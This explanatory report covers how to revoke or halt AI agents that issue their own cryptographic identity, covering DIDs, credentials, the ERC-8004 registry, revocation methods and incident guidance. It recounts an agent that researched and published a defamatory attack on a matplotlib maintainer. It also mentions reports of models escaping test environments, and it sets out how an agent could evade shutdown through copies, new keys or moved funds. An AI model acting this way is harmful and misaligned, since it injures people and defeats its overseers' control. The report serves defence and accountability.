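# Revoking or halting a misbehaving AI agent when no central authority issues its identity

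## How an agent can have an identity that nobody issued

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to act over many steps without a person approving each one. It may write and run code, buy things, answer customers or set other agents to work. Its operator is the person or organisation that set it running and can normally stop it. If the operator is slow or unwilling to do so, someone else can often step in, because an agent's identity usually comes from somebody who can revoke it. For example, a company's IT department can delete the account it created for an agent.

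An agent can also create its own identity by generating a cryptographic key and using it as its name. It can enter itself in a public registry that has no administrator and run on machines it rents for itself. If such an agent starts doing harm, there is no central authority to contact. Stopping it requires finding the parties that supply it or deal with it, and getting enough of them to stop.

Software of this kind already exists. Conway Research develops self-running agents that it calls automatons. According to the company, an automaton generates a wallet (a key pair for holding and sending digital money) when it first starts up, and that wallet is its identity. The automaton registers itself on a blockchain. It can then rent Linux servers, run models from several large AI companies, register domain names and pay in stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to keep the value of a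 dollar, all without a human having to open an account. But the servers come from Conway's own cloud service, so the company could still switch off much of this.

Commercial platforms can issue identifiers to their own agents, but a privately hosted agent has no comparable issuer, and nobody can force it to take an identifier. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, lists this among the failures specific to open environments, where agents meet without a shared authority over them. It adds that if an agent in such an environment could copy itself, obtain computing power and evade shutdown, no party could enforce a stop across the whole environment.

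Suppose an invented agent (the example agent) made its own key, added its own entry to an on-chain registry, and started two sub-agents. It gets everything else from suppliers: a credential from an independent auditor, an ordinary domain name, a rented server, a model that it reaches through a paid interface, and a balance in a dollar stablecoin. Those suppliers have most of the practical chances to stop the agent.

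### Keys and signatures

A private key is a very large random number that its holder keeps secret. A program uses it to compute a second number, the public key, through a calculation that is easy to do but that nobody has a practical way to reverse. The holder can show the public key to anyone.

To sign a message, the holder's program combines it with the private key to produce a short string, the signature. Anyone who has the message, the signature and the public key can then check that the matching private key produced the signature and that the message has not changed at all since it was signed. The person checking never sees the private key.

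On Ethereum, the blockchain that matters most below, a private key is a 256-bit number, so there are about 10^77 possible keys. Two programs that each choose a key at random will not, in practice, choose the same one, so no administrator has to assign keys. Telephone numbers do need an administrator, because two subscribers might otherwise choose the same number. The agent's identifier, the name by which others recognise it, is the public key or a shorter string computed from it.

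An agent can prove that it controls its identifier in one exchange. It sends the identifier to a verifier, which is any party that checks the agent's identity before dealing with it. The verifier replies with a random string it has never used before. The agent signs the string, and the verifier checks the signature against the public key. Because the string is new each time, an eavesdropper can't impersonate the agent by replaying a recorded login.

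An agent can do all this with little help. ClawHub's *ERC8004 Agent*, a ready-made package of instructions for agents, covers creating a wallet, registering, and signing in to a server by answering such a challenge. The documentation of Base, a blockchain built on top of Ethereum, describes a variant in which the agent registers its public key once and then signs every request it sends. In the ClawHub package, a separate server holds the private keys, so whoever runs that server could cut the agent off from its identity by refusing to sign. This would not work on an agent that keeps its key in its own files.

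### What an issuer can take back

A passport, by contrast, comes from an office that decides who the holder is, prints the document and keeps a record. If the office cancels the passport, border guards who consult the record will turn the holder away.

Company accounts for agents follow the same pattern. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, describes how an administrator would remove an agent from a firm. A delete command goes to the firm's central identity system, which has to notify every connected system to remove the agent from its access lists. The paper distinguishes this from revoking the agent's current credentials. An agent that has lost only its credentials may keep its registration and trust relationships and be able to use them to regain access.

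A website that shows a padlock in the browser also makes its own key, as the example agent did. A certificate authority then signs a certificate stating that the key belongs to the site's domain name. The authority can later withdraw the certificate, but it can't disable the key, which still produces valid signatures. Browsers that learn of the withdrawal stop accepting those signatures. The new element is verifiers that accept a self-made key with no authority vouching for it, which leaves no certificate for anyone to withdraw.

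South lists several possible models for agent identity, including a "sovereign" one in which the agent manages its own keys and asserts its identity directly to others. In the same paper, South argues that a governable system of autonomous agents needs a fast and verifiable way to erase a rogue agent across every organisation it deals with. These two ideas are hard to reconcile, because an agent with a sovereign identity has no identity provider that could erase it.

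### Decentralised identifiers and credentials

The World Wide Web Consortium has a standard format for identifiers of this sort, called the decentralised identifier, or DID. A DID is a line of text in three parts, such as did:example:123456789abcdefghi. The first part is always "did". The second names a method, a rulebook for creating, looking up, updating and deactivating one type of identifier. The third is a string specific to that identifier. Looking up a DID yields a DID document, a small file that lists the public keys others can use to verify the agent and, often, the addresses where they can reach it. Whoever can change that document is the DID's controller, and the standard expressly allows the controller to be autonomous software.

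*Decentralized Identifiers (DIDs) v1.1* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2026) notes that outside authorities issue most identifiers in use today and decide what they refer to and when to revoke them. DIDs are meant to remove that dependence. No third party can delete or disable a DID without its controller's consent, and a controller can have as many DIDs as it likes.

Sporny and colleagues describe freedom from administrators as the ideal case, but the DID format also allows identifiers that depend on central systems. The did:web method, for instance, keeps the DID document on an ordinary website, so whoever takes over the domain name also takes over the identifier. Anyone trying to stop an agent therefore has to check which method its DID uses before concluding that nobody can cancel it.

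The other qualification is that an identifier doesn't pick out a particular running program. A controller can hand its private key to someone else or copy it, and Sporny and colleagues point out that cryptography alone can't reveal whether this has happened. A valid signature shows that somebody with the key signed, but not which program that was, on which machine, or whether several copies are running at once. A verifier can refuse to accept the key's signatures, but the refusal does nothing to whoever holds the key.

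A bare key also gives a verifier no evidence of whether the agent is any good. Credentials, which are signed statements about an agent made by someone else, provide that evidence. *Verifiable Credentials Overview v1.0* (Bernstein, Burnett and colleagues, 2026) describes three roles, using a university degree as the example. The issuer is the university, which makes and signs the statement. The holder is the graduate, who keeps it and shows it to others. The verifier is an employer's system that checks the degree before a hiring decision.

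For the example agent, the auditor is the issuer. It signs a statement that the agent with this identifier passed a certain inspection on a certain date. The agent stores this credential and shows it to, say, an online shop. The shop checks that the auditor's signature is genuine and that the party showing the credential controls the identifier named in it. A careful shop also checks whether the auditor has since withdrawn the credential, which the auditor can announce in a public status list.

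The auditor can withdraw its own statement without anyone's permission. But the withdrawal only has an effect if shops ask for the credential and check its status, and nothing forces them to do either. An agent can also use a second key to sign flattering statements about itself, so a verifier can rely on a credential only as far as it has reason to trust the issuer.

### Blockchains and the ERC-8004 registry

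A blockchain is a record of transactions of which many computers each keep their own copy. Validators are the computer operators who help decide which transactions the chain accepts, and they add new entries in batches called blocks. On Ethereum, they put down a deposit that they can lose for cheating. Each block contains a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so changing an old entry would break the chain of fingerprints from there on, and the other computers would reject the altered copy. A smart contract is a program that lives on the blockchain. Anyone can send it a transaction for a fee, all the validators run the same code, and the code alone determines who may change what. If the code gives outsiders no way to delete an entry, no administrator can delete it for them.

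ERC-8004 is a design for an agent registry made of such contracts. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) published the first draft, *ERC-8004*, in August 2025 so that agents from different organisations could find one another and judge which to trust. In that draft, each entry contained a number, a domain name and a blockchain address, and only the agent's own address could create or update it. The version that went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026 made each entry a token that its owner can transfer. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, counted more than 170,000 entries on Ethereum, Base and BNB Smart Chain by mid-May, most of them placeholders with no working agent behind them.

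The identity registry gives each new agent the next free number and a token in the format used for digital collectibles. Anyone can register, and nobody reviews the application. The token points to a registration file, stored elsewhere, which can give the agent's name, description, service addresses, DIDs and wallets. The token's owner can change the pointer, appoint operators (here meaning only addresses with permission to edit the entry), or transfer the token.

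This last power complicates any attempt to ban an agent. The ratings are attached to the number, which passes to the buyer, while the seller keeps its old key and software. Banning the number may therefore penalize an innocent buyer, and banning the key leaves the entry usable under its new owner. The key that owns the entry can also be separate from the key the agent uses for daily work, as Alchemy, a blockchain infrastructure company, recommends. If a human operator keeps the owner's key, an accountable person can still edit or withdraw what the entry advertises. The example agent holds both keys itself.

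In the reputation registry, clients leave scores and labels about agents. According to Xiong and colleagues, the deployed contract rejects ratings from an agent's owner and operators and accepts them from other addresses. A client can revoke its own rating, which flags the rating without removing it, and anyone can attach a reply. In an earlier version, described by De Rossi and colleagues, the agent authorised each client to give feedback when it accepted a task, which would have let a dishonest agent choose its own critics. Without that step, a victim can post a warning that the agent can't take down, but a stranger who never dealt with the agent can also post a false one.

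The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, for example by re-running a task or relying on evidence from a sealed part of a processor. The checkers are called validators, a name also used for the unrelated operators who run the blockchain. According to a later version of Ethereum's *ERC-8004* than the first draft, only the agent's owner or an operator of its entry can request a check, and only the checker named in the request can answer, so an outsider who suspects an agent can't use the registry to force an inspection. Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of this registry on the main networks by 13 May 2026, and 0G, a blockchain project that hosts the other two registries, describes it as still evolving.

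An outsider can't remove an agent from any of the three. The specification lists functions for registering and updating entries but none for deleting them, and Ethereum's page presents the permanence of on-chain pointers as a protection for the audit trail. This helps because an agent that has cheated people can't erase the record of their complaints. But the blockchain keeps only the pointer to the registration file. If the file is on an ordinary web server, the company that runs the server can take the file down, and the pointer will no longer lead to it.

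The registry's own code may also be open to change. On Mantle, another blockchain, the public explorer Mantlescan shows an upgradeable proxy at the identity registry's address. An upgradeable proxy is a contract that passes every call to a second contract, which can be replaced. According to *UPGRADEABLE IMPLEMENTATION*, a developers' note in a copy of the registries' source code, only the contract's owner can authorise a replacement. If the live contracts follow that note, whoever holds the owner's key could in principle make the registry ignore an agent, although the old entries would stay in the chain's history. The key holder would then be an exception to the claim that "nobody can delete it", and most descriptions of the system don't mention this party.

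### Revoking, delisting, blocking, freezing and halting

"Shutting down" an agent can mean at least five different things. Revoking declares a credential or delegated permission no longer valid. Delisting removes the agent from a registry or from search results. Blocking means refusing to deal with the agent, which each verifier does for itself. Freezing prevents the assets at a given address from moving. Halting stops the agent's program everywhere it runs. Different parties have the power to take these actions, and taking one does not accomplish the others.

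Suppose the auditor learns that the example agent has been taking payment for work it never delivers, and revokes the agent's audit credential. Shops that require a valid audit then refuse to deal with the agent. But its key still produces valid signatures, its registry entry remains, and customers who never asked about audits keep paying it.

A website for searching the registry then delists the agent. New customers who use that site won't find it, but anyone who reads the blockchain directly will, and so will every old customer who saved its address. One of the defrauded shops also blocks the agent's key. The agent can still trade with other shops, or it can make a second key in a fraction of a second and return to the same shop unrecognized, though without its audit and ratings.

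Next the stablecoin's issuer freezes the balance at the agent's address. This has more effect, because the agent can no longer use that money to pay for its server or its model. But the server runs until the prepaid period ends, and the program halts then only if the agent hasn't found other income, such as fees collected in another currency or at a new address.

The hosting company can halt the example agent by switching off its rented server, but only if no other copy is running elsewhere. Even then, the two sub-agents may still be running on other machines with their own keys. If nobody has taken the other steps, the credential is still valid, the entry still advertises the agent's services, and anyone with the private key can still spend the money. Someone with a backup of the program and the key can restart the agent a month later, and it will appear to every verifier as the same agent,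 with the same good reputation.

The table lists who holds each power over the example agent and what the agent still has if only that party acts.

| Action | Who can do it | What the agent can still do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Revoke | The auditor, for the credential it issued | Sign with its key, spend its money, and deal with anyone who doesn't ask for the audit or doesn't check its status |
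| Delist | Each search site or marketplace, for its own listings; for the on-chain entry, at most the holder of an upgrade key | Serve customers who already have its address or who read the blockchain directly |
| Block | Each verifier, for itself alone | Deal with all other verifiers, and approach the same one under a new key |
| Freeze | The stablecoin's issuer, for balances in that coin | Run until prepaid services end, and earn in other currencies or at new addresses |
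| Halt | The operator, if it controls every copy; the hosting company, for its own server; the model's provider can cut off the model but not the surrounding program | Nothing while no copy runs; anyone with the program and the key can restart it under the same identity, and the sub-agents may carry on |

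## Identifying the agent and finding who can stop it

Before using these powers, someone has to work out which agent did the harm and who supplies it. In February 2026, a volunteer programmer had a detailed public record of what an agent had done to him but still couldn't find out who was running it.

### The MJ Rathbun case

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the programming language Python, with about 130 million downloads a month. Its volunteers were getting so many poor AI-written contributions that they had begun to require that any new code have a human behind it who could show that they understood it. Then an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun, using the account crabby-rathbun, proposed a small speed improvement on GitHub, where the project keeps its code. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, noted at the time that the proposal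 was plainly AI-generated and answered a request labelled "Good first issue". Shambaugh, who closed the proposal, explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the project reserves such tasks for beginners to learn on.

The agent replied with a link to an article of about 1,100 words on its own blog, accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. In his first post on the affair, *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (saved by Longterm Wiki), Shambaugh says the agent searched his past contributions for material to portray him as a hypocrite, speculated that he felt threatened, presented invented details as fact, and looked for personal information about him online. About a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its blog.

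A reader explained to him how to extract the account's activity from GitHub. The data showed that the agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. It published the attack 8 hours into this 59-hour stretch. It posted an apology before the stretch ended, but the attack stayed online.

None of this led to a person. Shambaugh publicly asked everyone who ran OpenClaw, the agent software behind MJ Rathbun, to check whether the agent was theirs. He asked anyone claiming it to send him a unique string and then post the same string from one of the agent's accounts. This was an improvised version of the challenge an agent answers to prove it controls its key, and it has a similar weakness, because anyone who stole the account's password would also pass.

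The operator came forward anonymously in mid-February. They had run OpenClaw on a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the rest of the hardware, and given the agent its own accounts to protect their personal data. They had also switched between models from several providers so that no single company could see everything the agent was doing. They said they wanted to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. They told it to find bugs, fix them, schedule its own work and blog about it, and otherwise sent it messages of five to ten words. When it reported the angry reaction to its article, they told it to "act more professional". According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, they apologised to Shambaugh but did not explain why they had left the agent running for six days after the attack.

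Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account then became inactive. The operator presumably switched the agent off. The agent had published a post about its configuration titled "My Internals – Before The Lights Go Out", which suggests the shutdown was planned.

Other parties could have stopped some of the agent's activity. GitHub hosted both the account and the blog and could have removed them, which would have taken the attack offline, but the program would have kept running on its virtual machine. Each model provider could have refused to serve the agent if it had recognised it from the part of the agent's traffic it handled, but the operator could then have switched to another provider. Only the operator could stop everything at once, and nobody could reach the operator until the operator chose to write.

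### Who decided on the attack

Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote and published the article without the operator ordering or approving it, 20% that the operator directed it, and 5% that a person was posing as an agent.

His case for autonomy rests partly on timing. The agent researched and wrote posts of about a thousand words back to back, faster than a person could have done by hand. The posts also contained obvious factual errors of the kind language models make, whereas the operator's own message had spelling mistakes and a different type of apostrophe. An OpenClaw agent's personality is set by its "soul" document, a plain-text file that the agent can edit. MJ Rathbun's included instructions to have strong opinions and not to stand down. The 75% covers both the possibility that the operator wrote these lines and the possibility that the agent added some of them while revising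 the file. He gave no separate odds for the two.

On the other side, the operator was anonymous, could have invented the document, and could have sent the agent messages at any point in the 59 hours. Somebody also created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency within two hours of the story spreading. If the operator created it, they had a reason to seek attention, but Shambaugh thought opportunistic strangers were more likely to be responsible. The 5% reflects behavior on Moltbook, a social network for agents, where researchers at Tsinghua University estimated that people posing as bots accounted for 54% of activity.

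The activity record is good evidence that software did the posting, but much weaker evidence about who chose the target. The operator could have chosen it with one short message that would leave no trace on GitHub, so Shambaugh had to rely heavily on the operator's word.

He argues that the answer matters little to victims, because personalised harassment is now easy to produce and hard to trace either way. He is right about the harm, but the answer matters to someone trying to stop an agent. A careless operator can switch it off within minutes of reading a complaint, while one who ordered the attack may take the complaint as a warning and move the agent elsewhere.

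### From a complaint to a diagnosis

Suppose a shop paid the example agent to write a product catalogue and never received one. The shop has some emails, a record of the payment and the agent's identifier.

The shop should first save dated copies of the agent's website, registration file and DID document, because the agent can rewrite the first two, and perhaps the third, at any time. It should also save the exact text of any signed message, which it will need to check the signature. The blockchain will keep the payment and the registry entry. If the hosting company is willing to help, it should copy the server's disk and memory before switching the machine off, because shutting it down erases the memory. Whoever holds that copy should guard it carefully, because it will probably contain the agent's private key.

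The next step is to connect the fraud to a key. The best evidence is an offer of the catalogue signed by the agent. A matching name, logo or description proves almost nothing, because anyone can copy these into a new registry entry. A payment to the agent's address is better evidence, though someone trying to frame the agent could also have given the shop that address. Asking the agent to sign a fresh string would show that it controls its key today, but not that it sent last week's emails.

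The payment record may also help find a person. Someone usually has to put the first money into a new wallet to cover its fees. If that money came from an exchange that checks its customers' identities, the exchange has a name on file, but it will normally want a request from the police or a court before releasing it.

The shop then has to decide what kind of incident this is. If an impostor used the agent's name, the offer will have no valid signature, and the remedy is to take down the fake website and warn other customers. Blocking the real agent's key would hurt an innocent party and would not stop the impostor.

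A thief who has the key can produce valid signatures, so the genuine agent may have done nothing wrong. Switching off the agent's server will not help, because the thief can sign from any computer. Shops need to stop accepting the key, and the auditor needs to withdraw the credential attached to it. Depending on the DID method, the rightful owner may be able to put a new key in the DID document, but the thief may be able to do so first. An owner who keeps a separate key for the registry entry has a better chance of regaining control of it. The example agent keeps both keys itself, so one break-in could expose both. If the owner regains control, the auditor can issue a new credential for a new key, which it should not do for an agent that cheated.

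If the agent itself took the money, blocking its key and halting its program both make sense, and the remaining question is why it did so. If its operator told it to cheat, the shop should go to the suppliers and the police without alerting the operator. If it went wrong without instructions, the operator is the quickest person to call. If an outsider hijacked it with a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in something the agent reads, such as a web page or an email, it needs to be offline until someone finds and removes the source, but it may not need a new identity. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026), a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly distinguishes an AI system that is the victim of an attack from one that an attacker uses to deceive others.

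These cases can be hard to tell apart from outside. A sudden change in behaviour, payments to an unfamiliar address, or two contradictory signed messages sent at about the same time would each suggest theft but not prove it. A dishonest operator also has a reason to claim that the key was stolen. So shops should stop accepting the key even before they know the cause. A temporary block protects them in both cases, and they can lift it if the operator's account checks out. Steps that are harder to undo, such as destroying the agent's files, should wait.

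Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that responders who don't grasp the scope of an incident may suspend an entire system unnecessarily. For instance, if the example agent's hosting account also runs unrelated programs, closing the account would stop those too.

Once the shop has diagnosed the problem, it can list everything the agent needs to keep operating. The registration file gives the agent's service addresses. A public lookup of the domain name shows which company registered it, and a lookup of the server's network address usually shows who hosts it. The payment record identifies the stablecoin and therefore its issuer. The audit credential identifies the auditor, who may know who ordered the inspection. Sub-agents may appear as registry entries with the same owner or as addresses that the agent regularly pays.

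The model is harder to identify, because customers see only the agent's replies. The hosting company can often tell which outside services the server contacts, but it is unlikely to share this with a stranger. Similarly, Shambaugh could see that the agent used GitHub, but he learned about the virtual machine and the rotating model providers only when the operator described them.

### What official guidance asks of operators and victims

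After the MJ Rathbun case, Shambaugh called for rules that would identify AI agents and trace them to their owners, make operators liable, and require platforms to enforce all this. If an agent has only a self-made identifier, the victim has no one to contact. Binding every agent to a registered person would make it much faster to find someone who can stop it, if the registration was genuine.

Three US government agencies, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), have published guidance on a related problem, what AI companies should do when their own agents misbehave. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. "Super intelligence"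 is the government's current term for AI. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that the guidance followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others said that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations.

Most of the detailed advice concerns preparation. An organisation should give an agent only the access its task requires, send its network traffic through a monitored gateway, and look for ways the agent could copy its model or run one unobserved. It should build the means to block or terminate the agent quickly, decide in advance how to respond to particular scenarios, and automate enforcement of those decisions. It should also hold drills and open a channel for outsiders to report harm. During an incident, the practices put collecting evidence ahead of shutting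 the activity down. Afterwards, the organisation should check its containment before restarting the agent. It should also coordinate with the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly. Johnson adds that senior executives should be personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project.

The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. Actions ordered by the operator or caused by a prompt injection don't qualify, because the document treats both as instructed. So an organisation can't classify an incident until it has made the diagnosis described above. MJ Rathbun's article would probably qualify if the agent acted alone. The soul document's only stated rule was not to be an asshole or leak private information, and the article arguably broke the first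 half. If the operator ordered the attack, the article would fall outside the definition, although the harm to Shambaugh would be the same.

In a December opinion column, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) complained that NIST's playbook leaves victims "dangerously exposed". The complaint fits the October guidance. The reporting channel helps a victim who knows which company to write to, but Shambaugh had no such company. NIST, NSA and CISA say the practices may also apply to those who deploy agents, but a voluntary document is unlikely to lead an anonymous hobbyist to set up an incident desk.

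NIST's work suggests that the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users is unsettled. NIST held a workshop on AI incidents in May 2026 with more than 400 participants, and its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying those responsibilities among the areas for future work.

### What the example agent depends on

The shop therefore has to contact the suppliers itself, and the order in which they act matters. Suppose the auditor needs 1 day to respond, the hosting company 2, the model provider 4 and the stablecoin issuer 10. If the shop contacts each one only after the previous one has acted, the process takes 17 days. If it contacts all of them on the first day, the process takes 10. The server then goes down on day 2, but the agent's money stays usable until day 10. If another copy of the program is running somewhere, it has eight days to rent a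 new server.

Hosting companies often forward complaints to the customer so the customer can fix the problem. Here the customer may be the agent, which would read the complaint and could move its money before anyone acted. The shop should ask each supplier to keep the complaint confidential and include the evidence in the first message so that nobody has to write back for it.

The response times in the table are rough estimates, not measurements. They assume a well-documented complaint from a private business. A request from the police or a court could get a much faster response.

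| What the agent depends on | Who controls it | How to reach them | Likely response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit credential | The auditor | The contact address on the auditor's website, quoting the credential and the agent's identifier | Hours to 2 days, plus the time until shops next check its status |
| Rented server, including any files on it | The hosting company | Its abuse desk, found by looking up the server's network address | 1 day to a week |
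| Paid model interface | The model provider | Its misuse report form, but first someone has to identify the provider, probably through the host or the operator | Several days once identified |
| Domain name | The registrar that sold it, and the registry that runs the ending, such as .com | The abuse contact in the public domain record | Days to weeks for a payment dispute, less for obvious phishing |
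| Stablecoin balance | The coin's issuer | Usually through the police or a court, with the address and payment records | Days to weeks to get a decision, minutes to carry it out |
| Listings on search sites | Each site | Its report form or support address | Days, separately for each site |
| On-chain registry entry | The agent, and possibly whoever can upgrade the registry's code | The project's public contact, if it has one | Probably no removal |
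| The agent's private keys | The agent, and anyone with a copy | Nobody outside can withdraw them | None |
| Two sub-agents | The example agent, and the suppliers of each sub-agent | A separate search for each one | Unknown until someone finds their suppliers |

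## Withdrawing the credentials an agent relies on

Nobody else can revoke the example agent's self-made key, but the auditor can withdraw its credential. Each shop that requires a valid audit will then turn the agent away once it next checks the credential's status. A shop that never checks will keep accepting the agent until the credential expires. The exposure time runs from the decision to revoke until the last verifier stops accepting the agent.

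Suppose a shop downloads an auditor's status information at noon and keeps the copy for five minutes. One second later, the auditor revokes an agent's credential. The agent logs in at 12:04:59, and the shop, still relying on its old copy, opens a session that lasts an hour. The agent can therefore trade until 1:04:59 p.m., about 65 minutes after the revocation. Checking before every transaction instead of once at login would shorten this delay by an hour, while keeping the copy for one minute instead of five would shorten it by only four minutes.

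In general, a shop that checks revocation status is exposed for at most the time the issuer takes to publish the revocation, plus the time the shop keeps its copy of the revocation data, plus the length of a session. The methods below differ mainly in how they shorten the first two.

### Revocation lists and live queries

Most of the evidence on revocation comes from website certificates. The oldest method is the certificate revocation list, a signed file in which a certificate authority records the serial number of each certificate it has withdrawn, the time and often a reason. Each certificate contains the address of its list. In *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (2014), Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues found that authorities had updated over 95% of these lists within the previous 24 hours. Browsers and other programs typically downloaded the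 lists only every few hours or days, so they caused most of the delay.

Browsers had reason to download revocation lists rarely, because the lists are large. They grow in proportion to the number of revocations, as *Delegation and Revocation, the Missing Links in the Web's Chain of Trust* (2019) points out. According to Mozilla's *CRLite*, about 3,000 active lists total 300 megabytes, which no browser downloads in full every day. Those lists cover some four million revoked certificates, at roughly 75 bytes each.

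The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) replaces the download with a query about one certificate. The browser sends the authority the certificate's serial number and gets back a signed answer about its status. This can be very fast, but the authority learns which site someone at a particular network address is visiting. Browsers usually sent the queries unencrypted, so anyone on the path between the browser and the authority could learn this too. Mozilla found that the query also delayed the connection by a median of 100 milliseconds. If shops used this method to check the example agent, the auditor would learn which shops it dealt with and when.

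A verifier that relies on a live query must also decide what to do when no answer comes. It can fail open and accept the certificate, or fail closed and refuse it. Browsers have mostly failed open, because otherwise a fault at one authority would make all its customers' websites unreachable. But this lets an attacker who controls a victim's network connection block the query and use a revoked certificate. Netcraft, an internet security company, noted that revocation lists may protect slightly better here, since the browser may have downloaded them earlier on a trusted network.

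The example agent doesn't control the connection between a shop and the auditor, so it can't block one shop's query in this way. But it could pay someone to flood the auditor's server with traffic. Shops that fail open would then accept the agent, and shops that fail closed would turn away every honest agent with a credential from the same auditor. A shop could reasonably fail closed for large payments and use its last stored answer for small ones.

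In a variant called OCSP stapling, the website fetches the signed answer and attaches it to its certificate. This removes the privacy leak and the extra delay for the visitor, but according to heise online's *Schedule published*, it did not catch on with browser makers. Stapling would suit agents fairly well. The agent would have to present a recent statement from its auditor, and a shop would refuse the agent if the statement was missing or too old.

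*X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026) proposes using OCSP for agents, even as much of the web gives it up. The paper is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), not an adopted internet standard. Issuers would update their answers within 60 seconds of a revocation, and verifiers would check on every interaction, because an agent can do a lot of damage between checks. If a million agents each made one request a second and verifiers checked every one live, issuers would have to answer a million queries a second. Stapling would reduce this load, which is presumably why Sharif recommends that issuers support it.

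### Lists small enough for every verifier

CRLite, which Mozilla introduced for all desktop users with Firefox 137, shrinks revocation lists enough for every browser to store them. Firefox downloads a snapshot of about 4 megabytes every 45 days and small updates every 12 hours in between, on average 300 kilobytes a day. The snapshot takes up about one byte per revoked certificate instead of 75. Firefox looks up certificates on the user's computer, so the lookups don't reveal to anyone else which sites the user visits. If Mozilla's server is unreachable, lookups still work, but the copy gets older.

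The saving comes from a data structure called a filter, which tests whether an item is in a set without storing the items. A filter built from every revoked certificate matches all of them, but it also matches some valid ones. So Mozilla checks it against all known certificates and adds a second filter to correct the errors. This check requires a complete list of certificates, which Mozilla takes from Certificate Transparency logs, public records of the certificates that authorities issue. Agents have no comparable log. Sharif recommends that issuers enter agent certificates in such logs, but an auditor may not want to publish its client list.

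Chrome has used a smaller list of revoked certificates, which Google selects by hand. By Mozilla's count, it contains about 35,000 revocations, or 1% of the total, and takes 600 kilobytes a day. Selecting only the dangerous cases is difficult because about half of all revocations have no stated reason. A large share of the world's browsers may therefore still accept a certificate even if an authority revokes it correctly and on time.

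The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has a simpler design for the kind of credential the auditor issued. The auditor assigns each credential a bit in a long list and changes that bit from 0 to 1 to revoke the credential. A standard list has at least 131,072 bits, or 16 kilobytes. If 1% of the bits in a list of this minimum size are 1s, compression could in theory reduce it to about 1.3 kilobytes. A million agents would need eight such lists.

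Because a shop downloads the whole list, the auditor learns only that the shop is checking one of up to 131,072 credentials. This privacy depends on agents sharing the list, so an auditor that secretly gave one agent its own list could see every shop that checked that agent. A shop that has seen a credential once also knows its position in the list and can keep checking its status long after the agent has left.

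A shop that downloads a fresh list every five minutes fetches it 288 times a day, a total of 4.7 megabytes without compression. For 10,000 shops, the auditor would have to answer about 33 requests a second, which an ordinary web server can handle. If the server fails, shops can use their stored copy until the auditor's time limit runs out. After that, they have to either accept agents whose credentials they can't check or refuse them.

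The IETF's version works similarly but can use two, four or eight bits per credential. With two bits, the same list takes 32 kilobytes and has room for a third status, suspended. The W3C design uses a separate list for suspensions. Suspension lets the auditor act before anyone knows whether the example agent cheated or a thief stole its key.

### Cryptographic accumulators

A cryptographic accumulator compresses a whole set of valid credentials into a single number. Suppose the auditor has issued three credentials and assigned them the prime numbers 3, 5 and 7. It takes a public number g, raises it to the power 3 × 5 × 7, and publishes the result, g^105. (All the arithmetic is modulo a very large number, meaning that only the remainder after division by it counts, and only the auditor knows that number's prime factors. Real systems also use much larger primes.)

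The agent with credential 3 receives g^35 as its proof. A shop cubes this and gets g^105, which confirms that the credential is valid. To revoke credential 5, the auditor publishes a new number, g^21. The agent with credential 3 now needs g^7, whose cube is g^21. It can calculate g^7 without help by squaring g^21 and dividing by its old proof, since 42 − 35 = 7. The agent with credential 5 would need a number whose fifth power is g^21, and nobody knows a practical way to find one without the auditor's secret factors.

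An agent can also use a technique called a zero-knowledge proof to show that it has a valid proof without revealing which credential that proof belongs to. This offers the strongest privacy of any of these methods. However, each time the auditor revokes a credential, all the remaining agents have to update their proofs, though they can process many changes at once. The extra work may be worthwhile for a person proving their age, but the example agent would gain almost nothing because it already shows every shop the same public identifier.

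### Short expiry

The auditor can also issue credentials that expire after an hour and stop renewing them when an agent misbehaves. Shops then only have to check the expiry time, without consulting a revocation list or querying the auditor. The auditor can tell that the agent is still requesting new credentials, but not where it uses them.

A million agents that each renew once an hour make about 278 requests a second (1,000,000 ÷ 3,600), which is a modest load. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free website certificates, handled more than 140,000 OCSP requests a second at its peak in 2025 (Aas, 2025, *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*). Its own servers answered about 15,000 of these, and a delivery network answered the rest.

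The weakness is that honest agents depend on the auditor staying online. If every credential lasts an hour and agents renew at the last moment, even a short outage locks out some honest agents, and an hour-long outage locks out all of them. Clocks also disagree slightly, so Sharif would allow a difference of up to five minutes, which adds to the exposure time.

| Method | Time until a verifier can notice | Main cost | What the issuer learns | If the issuer's service is unreachable |
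|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation list | Hours to days, as browsers have used it | Large downloads | That someone fetched the list | The verifier uses an old copy |
| OCSP | Seconds, if the issuer signs fresh answers and the verifier always asks | One query per check | Who checks which credential, and when | The verifier must accept or refuse without an answer |
| CRLite | Up to 12 hours after Mozilla publishes an update | A complete public log of certificates | Nothing about individual checks | The verifier uses an ageing copy |
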